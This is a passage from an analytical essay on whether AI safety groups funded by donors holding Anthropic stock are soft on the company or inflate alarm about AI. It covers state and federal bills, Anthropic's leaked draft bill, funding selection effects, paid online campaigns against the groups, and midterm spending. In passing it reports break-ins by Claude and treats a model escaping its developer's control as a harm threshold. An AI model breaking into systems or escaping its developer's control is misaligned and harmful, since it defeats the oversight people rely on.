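The next year California passed SB 53, a lighter law under which the largest developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and so did the safety groups that had worked on it. Because they agreed, their support doesn't show whether the groups go easy on the company. The law also put little money at stake, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The bill got weaker before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees it protects. Amodei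 has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The third dispute was about federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded but Vitalik Buterin mostly funded, also opposed it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic and the safety groups were again on the same side, so this case is no evidence that the groups would have opposed the company.

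### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft federal bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026, is a better test, because Anthropic wrote it and safety advocates disliked it. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

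Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026) described the main differences in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in Transformer. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry," pointed out that nothing would require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

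Preemption was a smaller part of the disagreement than it might seem, because the FRONTIER Act would also override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. An advocate who preferred that bill was already prepared to lose those state laws. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law.

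The figure of 50 people drew much of the public attention, including in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came straight from California law. SB 53 does use the same two numbers, but it uses them to define the risks that a developer has to plan for. In Anthropic's draft they would limit when the government could stop a model, which protects the company much more. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) adds that the numbers were always a compromise and that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have since strengthened the case for lower ones.

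Cimino said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. In a concession to the critics, he promised to revise the wording on preemption and to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down, but he has not yet made these changes.

The dispute is evidence against softness mainly because Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient, published one of the harshest attacks on the draft. Hashim wrote that the bill "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out" over its concern for safety. The issue also mattered commercially. The government had already taken down one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, by what Mowshowitz calls ad hoc means, so there was a real prospect that it would use a formal power to block models. However, Transformer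 is a publication, and journalists get credit for attacking powerful companies, while policy groups may not.

| Dispute | Anthropic's position | Groups with a known tie to its stock | Outcome | Evidence against softness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sought to weaken it, then mildly favorable | CAIS's political arm co-sponsored it | Lawmakers amended it, Newsom vetoed it | Moderate |
| SB 53 (2025) | In favor | No known dispute with Anthropic | Became law | None |
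| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Against | Future of Life Institute also against (weak tie) | Senate removed it | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Wrote it | Transformer attacked it | Anthropic promised revisions | Fairly strong |

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin followed up with nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was still putting safety first. They included the draft bill, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of Anthropic's commitment to slow down on its own if it couldn't show its models were safe enough. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were mostly due to a misconfiguration, a claim the company later walked back.

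Amodei answered at length. By Mowshowitz's account, he called four of the items ordinary business, defended two as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as blocking dangerous biology requests, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced the company's hand in several cases. (This is the same problem as with the safety groups. A costly act says less about someone's motives if they had little choice.)

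Amodei also told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism nearly every day. This should be a little reassuring to a group that worries about retaliation, but a public reply to a prominent critic doesn't show how Anthropic's staff would treat a small nonprofit hoping for their donations.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS and a large group of scientists, lawyers and technologists released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose central line is "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS organized the statement. In its announcement, CAIS added that Anthropic had pitched self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped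 its commitments to pause unilaterally and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

The signers agreed on little else. They included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the president of MIRI and three leaders of the Future of Life Institute, but also Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. One complaint in the statement is that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation." An advocate of strict rules could take this to mean weak rules, while someone like Verdon could take it to mean rules that hold back competitors.

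This is about as hostile a position as a safety group could take, and CAIS took it at a commercially sensitive moment. There are still some reasons not to make too much of it:

- The figure for CAIS's dependence on Open Philanthropy is from 2022 and 2023. If CAIS has since found other funders, it risked less by organizing the statement.
- Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has also advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic, for a token salary of one dollar. An xAI co-founder signed too. For people with ties to a competitor, attacking Anthropic isn't clearly against interest.
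- The statement probably cost Anthropic very little, since the company raised a record sum the next day.

Nobody from METR, Redwood Research, SaferAI or Coefficient is on the list of signers. Evaluators have good reason to stay out of campaigns whoever funds them, and METR had published a harsh review of Anthropic the month before, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean they are soft on the company, though a critic could read it that way. Calvin, who is clearly not soft on the company, isn't on the list either.

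### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's rating of Anthropic fell from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, a total drop of nearly a quarter. The essay counts three downgrades, but these scores show only two. Some of the drop may come from changes in SaferAI's scoring, because the last figure is converted from another scale.

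SaferAI, whose main funder is Tallinn, still ranks Anthropic first. A company would advertise its rank rather than its score, so the rank gives more reason for suspicion. But the Future of Life Institute, whose main funder is not Tallinn, also ranked Anthropic first in its 2025 index of AI companies, with a C+. Anthropic's first place therefore probably doesn't depend on who funds SaferAI.

An even better check would be to have people outside the field rate the companies' documents against SaferAI's criteria, with the companies' names removed. If they also ranked Anthropic first, the remaining worry would be the choice of criteria, on which an Anthropic researcher has advised.

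### Moskovitz on the pace of AI

In his statement on the day of the listing, Moskovitz asked every frontier developer to slow down and said that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing." He had expressed similar worries in several social media posts, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpted.

Moskovitz's call for a slowdown is weaker evidence than it looks. By November Amodei had published an essay arguing that companies must pace frontier development, so a call for everyone to slow down was close to Anthropic's stated position. Anthropic would also keep its lead if all companies slowed down. Moskovitz's statement to a newspaper doesn't commit him to anything, and a large grant to a campaign for a binding slowdown would be much stronger evidence of his priorities.

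Still, the statement makes it less likely that groups go easy on Anthropic for fear of displeasing Moskovitz. He also seems to have his own grievance with the company. He reportedly once believed it had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI, though some employees have said this was never an explicit commitment. Groups he funds therefore probably risk little by criticizing Anthropic's pace, which also means that doing so takes little courage.

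### Whether exposed funders avoid groups that want a pause

The case for the softness charge is stronger for funding decisions. Holly Elmore accused Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI US in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Her group was turned down, and she can't know Coefficient's motives. But the pattern she describes is plausible, because PauseAI US is the kind of group that a funder protecting Anthropic would reject.

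A grantmaker with no Anthropic stock might also reject it, believing that a pause is unlikely to happen, that protests put off legislators, or that research does more good per dollar.

Tallinn's record suggests that owning the stock doesn't determine a funder's position. He also invested in Anthropic, yet he signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Since two funders with stakes in the same company have treated the idea of a pause quite differently, something else must explain the difference, such as their views on AI or their taste for controversy. However, two funders are a very small sample.

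### How funding could tame a field without changing anyone's mind

Suppose a field starts with 100 groups, half critical of Anthropic and half friendly to it, and no group ever changes its views. In each round of grants, the main funder renews 90 percent of the friendly groups but only 70 percent of the critical ones. A group that loses its grant closes. After five rounds, about 30 friendly groups and 8 critical ones remain, so the critical share has fallen from 50 percent to 22 percent. In general:

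odds that a surviving group is critical = starting odds × (renewal rate for critical groups ÷ renewal rate for friendly groups)^number of rounds

A small bias has less effect. If the funder renewed 85 percent of the critical groups instead of 70 percent, those groups would still make up 43 percent of the field after five rounds. That would be hard to notice from outside, and the grantmakers might not notice it themselves.

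In this example, every surviving group could truthfully say that money had never changed what it wrote, and someone who compared its statements before and after its grants would find nothing wrong. The disputes over bills are limited as evidence in the same way, because they show only what funded groups did with the money.

Unlike in the example, new groups keep appearing in the real field, and critical ones can turn to other donors. But Coefficient also helps to create new groups, so it influences which groups enter the field as well as which survive. Few people make these choices. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior, and a job posting in which Coefficient expected one new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If those few people share a mild preference for groups that get along with AI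 companies, the field could shift far toward such groups without any instruction from Moskovitz.

A critic who blames the drift on the stock would still have to show that the stock caused the preference. A grantmaker who favors applicants with experience at a frontier developer would shape the field in much the same way, and might see this only as a preference for expertise.

### Whether groups go easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI

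Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of how grantees treat the two companies. In 2025 Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of using a subpoena to intimidate Encode, and in 2026 he criticized Anthropic when its draft bill leaked. His record is suggestive, but Encode's funding is unconfirmed, and one person's criticism doesn't show how dozens of groups behave.

Counting criticisms of each company would not show much either, because the companies have done different things. OpenAI spent years trying to loosen its nonprofit parent's control, which drew more complaints than anything comparable at Anthropic. Anthropic attracts charges of hypocrisy that other companies avoid because they promise less. The MisAnthropic Statement singles it out for this reason, saying that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company."

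A fairer test would compare how groups react to the same conduct, such as weakening a safety policy or releasing a model before finishing its tests. If groups with exposed funders condemned OpenAI for this but excused Anthropic, while other groups condemned both, that would be evidence of softness. The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill suggests the opposite, since many advocates seem to have been angrier because they had expected better. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as promoting safety suddenly "on the defensive."

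### What applicants and insiders say about self-censorship

No former employee of a safety group appears to have said publicly that a funder asked for gentler treatment of Anthropic. This is only mild evidence that no funder has asked, because people who hope to keep working in a small field have reason to stay quiet, and those who censor themselves may never receive a request.

The complaints are mostly about what gets funded. The founder of Coordinal Research, whom Coefficient turned down, wrote that the field "systematically under-produces" the work he thinks it needs most. He also described living on his savings through six-month grant cycles without hearing from the funder. An applicant in that position would have good reason to guess what the funder wants and propose that. But he doesn't claim that he lost the grant for criticizing an AI company.

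A March 2026 essay described in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues more broadly that groups whose findings might lead to limits on the industry are at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. The argument is a reasonable description of how a selection effect could work, but it includes no cases.

Friendship may restrain people more directly than grants do. One writer on AI safety has described asking Anthropic employees at a happy hour about Moskovitz's belief that the company would not advance the frontier. They agreed that it was odd, the conversation moved on, and the writer later regretted letting it drop. Someone can go easy on a company in this way without thinking about its share price, so it would be hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of knowing people there.

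### Whether the rules these groups backed hurt small firms

The alarm charge has to be tested differently, by checking whether the rules that safety groups back fall on Anthropic's smaller competitors. SB 53 mostly doesn't apply to them. It covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its fines and heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

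An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second on this kind of work, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips are more efficient, so the compute threshold will apply to smaller firms as costs fall. But a startup would still avoid the heavier duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

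SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, but *thoughts on sb 1047* explains that it placed requirements only on "covered models". These were models that cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Newsom gave this limit as a reason for his veto, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that a law covering only the most expensive ones might give the public a false sense of security. He would have been unlikely to raise that objection to a bill designed to burden small firms.

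In 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, warning that its fines could threaten smaller companies. The version the legislature passed covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Safety advocates wanted the bill, so they and Anthropic were on opposite sides of the argument about small firms that the alarm charge relies on.

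A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy and detailed reports on its models before SB 53 required them, so complying probably cost it less than it cost a rival that had published little. The law may therefore have given Anthropic a slight advantage over other large developers, though hardly any over startups. The advantage can't have been large, because writing a safety framework costs far less than training a model.

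As Lansing points out, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors." This counts a little against the charge, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But lawyers put almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects to lose from those rules.

Some groups might gain from regulation whether or not their funding is tied to Anthropic's stock. Licensing, for example, could bring evaluators more work and influence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer companies "the least bothersome audits available." This is a sensible objection to Anthropic's draft, but an established evaluator would also raise it to keep out cheaper rivals.

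Small firms have more to fear from limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A size threshold doesn't protect a startup that builds on a free model, because a law that places no duties on the startup could still discourage the large developer from releasing the model. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter against restricting these models. OpenAI and Google eventually signed, but Anthropic didn't. Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Anthropic has never released such a model, so it could plausibly gain from restrictions. But Masnick's complaint is about Anthropic. To use it as evidence for the alarm charge, a critic would have to show that safety groups with exposed funders campaigned for the same restrictions more than groups without such funders did.

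## How the charges have affected the groups' credibility

The groups' credibility has suffered most clearly with the Trump administration, whose officials have publicly attacked the safety movement and its donors. There is much less sign of damage among members of Congress, journalists and voters. Within the field, the best-documented complaint is about one group's secret donors. Even where trust fell, it is hard to say how much the Anthropic stock contributed, because many of the critics also dislike effective altruism and oppose regulating AI.

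### Sacks's accusation and OpenAI's subpoenas

Well before the stock attracted much attention, officials suspected AI companies of wanting rules that would hold back competitors. Vice President JD Vance raised the possibility at a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the Platformer column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic.

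That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's czar for AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." By November he had extended the accusation to nonprofits. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that public distrust of AI came from a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex," with money from Moskovitz and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict AI rules or a moratorium and has traced much of their money to a few effective altruist donors.

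Sacks was right that a few rich donors supply much of the money, but that doesn't show that they manufactured the public's distrust. Bankman-Fried's grants had also ended three years earlier, when FTX collapsed.

During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, saying it wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. A sheriff brought one subpoena to the home of Encode's Nathan Calvin. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Calvin's account that OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin called the Musk case a pretext for intimidation. His suspicion seems reasonable, because OpenAI wouldn't normally need its critics' correspondence about a state bill to learn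 who funds them.

The theory that Musk funds AI safety nonprofits was weak. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, but he has not been one of the field's main funders in recent years. *OpenAI #15*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, treats the idea as the most amusing part of the scandal.

The subpoenas may even have helped Encode's reputation. Mowshowitz's post collects sympathetic reactions, including one from former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who was glad that Calvin had spoken up. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

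The charges probably also made some groups more cautious. When TechCrunch covered Sacks's accusation and the subpoenas, many nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. This is a real harm, but it affects the groups' willingness to speak rather than their credibility, and the pressure came from a company and a White House official. Critics who worry that money silences safety groups have found no equally well-documented evidence of donors doing so.

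### The resignation that set off the backlash

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in the thread that Bass cited. According to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), Coxon left two months before his equity vested. This counts against the alarm charge, because someone who gives up Anthropic shares does not profit when alarm raises their price.

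Critics could still object to Coxon's friends. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, mostly believed the story at first, then changed his mind after his son looked into it. He concluded that Coxon had feared AI doom before joining either company, and that an effective altruist network had helped him time and publicize his exit. Goertzel still thinks the fear is sincere. This is one of the few cases where a named person describes losing trust, and the reason was mainly an undisclosed affiliation rather than who owned Anthropic stock.

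The resignation also got the public's attention. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI gained more salience in a week than in the previous year. Many lawmakers called for regulation. The backlash against safety groups therefore began while their message was spreading unusually fast, so any separate effect of the attacks is difficult to measure.

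### Who was behind the attacks online

In an article published by Model Republic on September 25, Johnston tried to establish whether the backlash was sincere skepticism or an industry campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult," tying AI safety to the "woke left," criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

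All nine lines of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston suspects that critics turned to METR in particular because of Dario Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, which appeared around the same time. Much of the activity came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. He names, among others:

- Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants light regulation
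- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose founders are among that network's biggest donors
- Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI

Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. He also found that people with no known industry ties were posting heavily, and that a few critics on the left dismiss the fears as industry hype.

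His method can show that industry-linked accounts took part, but not how much of the skepticism they caused. He looked for accounts that were already pushing the narrative, so the sample provides little information about ordinary people who had doubts. The spike is also weak evidence of coordination, because a post with 173 million views would make both sides tweet more that week even if nobody had planned anything. Running the same analysis on accounts that defend safety groups would help test this, since their tweeting presumably spiked as well.

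The evidence that somebody paid for promotion is better. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had likely taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers." Their links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about the technology. Urban Legend declined to comment.

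The link to Innovation Council Action is less direct. Some of the campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, which makes the group a plausible client but doesn't prove that it paid. One influencer's post disclosed that it was an ad and named a different group, Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds. Hashim (2026) reports in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, Sacks's firm. Craft says that it is not a donor and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Innovation Council Action had also promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but Hashim found no sign that it had spent any of it.

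Model Republic has its own interest in the dispute. It is a publication of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI companies. Johnston runs the group, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. Other people can check the links Model Republic traced, so its interest matters less there. How it sorted tweets into lines of attack depends more on the author's judgment.

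A paid campaign shows only that somebody wanted to discredit the safety groups, not that they succeeded. But Johnston thinks the effort is working "in many ways," and says politicians and the White House have taken up its arguments.

### What the White House and Congress did next

On September 14, President Trump called AI risk a hoax in a series of posts and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism." Scribner (2026) wrote in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that top administration voices had targeted effective altruism that week. Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration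 was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Trump's question about the company heads resembles the alarm charge, because it implies that they must have a selfish reason for wanting rules. But Bass published his audit the same day, so the audit probably didn't cause the administration's turn. The attacks on effective altruism were also mostly about ideology and would have worked just as well against donors who owned no AI stock.

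Earlier in 2026, the administration had begun taking AI risk more seriously after a new frontier model made some officials reconsider, according to Platformer. Within weeks of the hoax posts, it had moved partway back toward that position. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting in mid-October. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to set up a way of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The administration would have had little reason to do this if it were convinced the warnings were a fraud. The groups seem to have lost credibility with the administration, though it still seems to take some of their warnings seriously.

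Sacks, who now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has kept up the accusation. In the autumn he warned that AI companies' calls for a government-coordinated slowdown amounted to "regulatory capture."

No hearing, subpoena or bill in Congress appears to have cited the funding ties, despite Bass's request for an investigation. Members kept asking for the kind of oversight that evaluators provide. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep one of OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight exists, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They may have different evaluators in mind from the ones that critics attack, but there is no sign in the letter that the charges had discredited outside oversight itself.

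Democrats then won control of Congress in November, which makes an inquiry along Bass's lines less likely. A Democratic committee might still want to examine AI companies' political spending, including Anthropic's.

### Journalists report the ties and keep using the groups

Some reporters had noticed the link between AI stock and safety funding before Bass did. On September 4, ten days before his post, TNW connected Redwood Research's budget to the coming AI listings. Crozier brought the charge to a Washington newspaper three days after the post. Readers who follow AI news are now more likely to know who funds the groups than they were a year ago.

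There is little sign that journalists stopped trusting the groups' findings. In November, two months after the charges spread, the Associated Press led a story with METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. But that is only one story, and AP might have covered the estimate because the number was striking. A more careful check would compare a few hundred articles from before and after mid-September, counting how often they quote safety groups and, when they do, how often they mention the group's funders.

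Anyone doing this would have to exclude paid coverage. Model Republic reports that four of the five articles from the site Trending Politics in the Urban Legend campaigns were sponsored content. Another site, Upward News, ran an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours. Readers can learn a lot about the clients from articles like these, but almost nothing about what journalists believe.

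### Why the midterms can't settle the matter

No well-known poll seems to have asked voters whether they trust AI safety groups, and most voters probably couldn't name one. The closest substitute is the 2026 midterms. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that committees favoring AI safeguards outspent the industry side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The larger figure combines spending by the Public First network and by a set of populist committees. Anthropic has given the network $40 million through an affiliated nonprofit. One of the populist committees, Guardrails Alliance, draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions and wants to make AI money a political liability.

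(The totals come from Transformer's tracker. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so the figures depend somewhat on what each one includes.)

The election results favored the safety side, but they may reflect party more than voters' confidence in that side. Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races that Gage lists. All 11 of the populists' targets lost too, but most were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First backed candidates in both parties. Of those Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost.

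The general-election races where the two sides' money met directly are more informative.

| House race | Industry money | Safety or populist money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana 1st | Backed Aaron Flint (Republican) | Opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Backed Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Opposed Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | Backed Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Backed Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |

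The Republican lost all three races, including the one where the Republican had the AI safety money. The sample is tiny, but party explains the results better than support for AI safety, which explains only two of them.

Candidates in a primary share a party, so party loyalty doesn't decide the result. The biggest AI fight of the year was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. That was about 42 percent of the two networks' spending in the primaries, according to figures from The Intercept summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so voters weren't choosing between trusting the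 warnings and rejecting them. The primary also took place in June, three months before the backlash.

Many voters may never have heard the funding charges during the campaign. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the outlet Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Some ads had messages unrelated to AI. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA," and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior."

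Voters also had reasons to dislike the AI industry that were unrelated to safety groups. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two, voters worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as voters worried about human extinction.

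The election makes it implausible that the charges had made support for AI safeguards a liability with voters generally. It can't isolate the effect of the charges, because that would require comparing similar voters in similar districts, some of whom had heard about the funding and some of whom had not.

### Secret donors to Public First Action

The most specific complaint about a safety group's honesty came from within the field. Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, passes money to three super PACs that must name theirs. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million from donors whose names remain secret had reached the super PACs this way.

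Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed at the time, and the nonprofit could not use Anthropic's $20 million gift to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from someone else. But the restriction is weaker than it seems, because if Anthropic's money pays for polling and public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

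Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue in AI policy, so secrecy about its donors exposed it to a charge of hypocrisy. It declined to discuss them. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher whose $500,000 donation is public because he gave it directly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is common in Washington, but it also keeps voters from finding out whether the hidden donors own AI-company stock. The six people who had given openly included Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, who both work at Anthropic.

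Transformer compared Leading the Future favorably on this point because its super PAC named all its donors. That comparison now looks weaker, because The Intercept later reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Some outsiders see no important difference between the two networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among donors who have given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and secretive nonprofits. (This total covers donations, so it can exceed what the committees spent on candidates.) The center, a campaign-finance watchdog, is concerned with money in politics whatever the donor's view of AI. Public First can say that it campaigns for tighter rules,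 but on this analysis a company is still giving money to influence how the government regulates it.

Anthropic's political donations are a more serious problem than a foundation owning some Anthropic shares. Anthropic chose to give the money, knows where it went and has a direct interest in the laws that the winning candidates will write. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a pro-regulation super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, though he disclosed the gift. Research groups that refuse company money could still suffer from the association, since few people outside the field distinguish between an evaluator and a political committee when both warn about AI.

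The industry side has suffered more clearly from its donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff objected, Hashim and Irwin report. A spokesman for Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway regretted giving at all. No donor seems to have publicly abandoned a safety group over its ties to Anthropic.

AI companies have also continued to work with the evaluators. OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor in November, after critics had spent two months claiming that Anthropic controlled METR. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and would have had good reason to object if it believed that. But a company might choose an evaluator because it expects lenient treatment, so the appointment is better evidence against favoritism toward Anthropic than against leniency toward AI companies in general.

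### What experiments on disclosure suggest

Medical researchers have tested how people react when they learn who paid for a study. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard and his colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American internists, of whom 269 responded. The trials varied in quality, and the summaries named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

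Company funding roughly halved the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug, compared with NIH funding (an odds ratio of 0.52). If 50 percent of doctors would have prescribed it after an NIH trial, about 34 percent would have after a company trial. The doctors discounted rigorous company trials as well as weak ones, so good methods may not protect an evaluator's credibility if its funder is unpopular.

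A later experiment, by contrast, found no clear effect from disclosing conflicts of interest. In a 2019 BMJ study, Leslie John and colleagues randomly varied whether peer reviewers at an emergency medicine journal saw authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Across 1,480 manuscripts and about 3,000 reviews, the average quality rating was 2.74 out of 5 with the statements and 2.70 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

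One plausible explanation is that the reviewers had the whole manuscript, while the doctors had only a short summary and used the funder as a clue to what they couldn't see. Readers of METR's published research are closer to the reviewers' position, and readers of its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic are closer to the doctors'. If that explanation is right, knowing about donors' stock should reduce trust most in embedded work, such as the assessment.

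The effect is probably a different size for AI safety groups. A drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug has a much stronger interest in the result than a foundation with a small share of Anthropic has in a METR report, so a neutral disclosure of the foundation's stock should do less harm. But the doctors read a single line about funding, while the public has heard politicians and influencers say that the funding proves a plot. Those accusations could do more harm than the tie warrants, especially among people who already trust the accusers.

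### What the groups changed

Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic stake in early 2025, before most of the charges. This was the most direct response to a worry about appearances, but Sacks still named Moskovitz later that year, and Bass still built his whole argument on the same shares.

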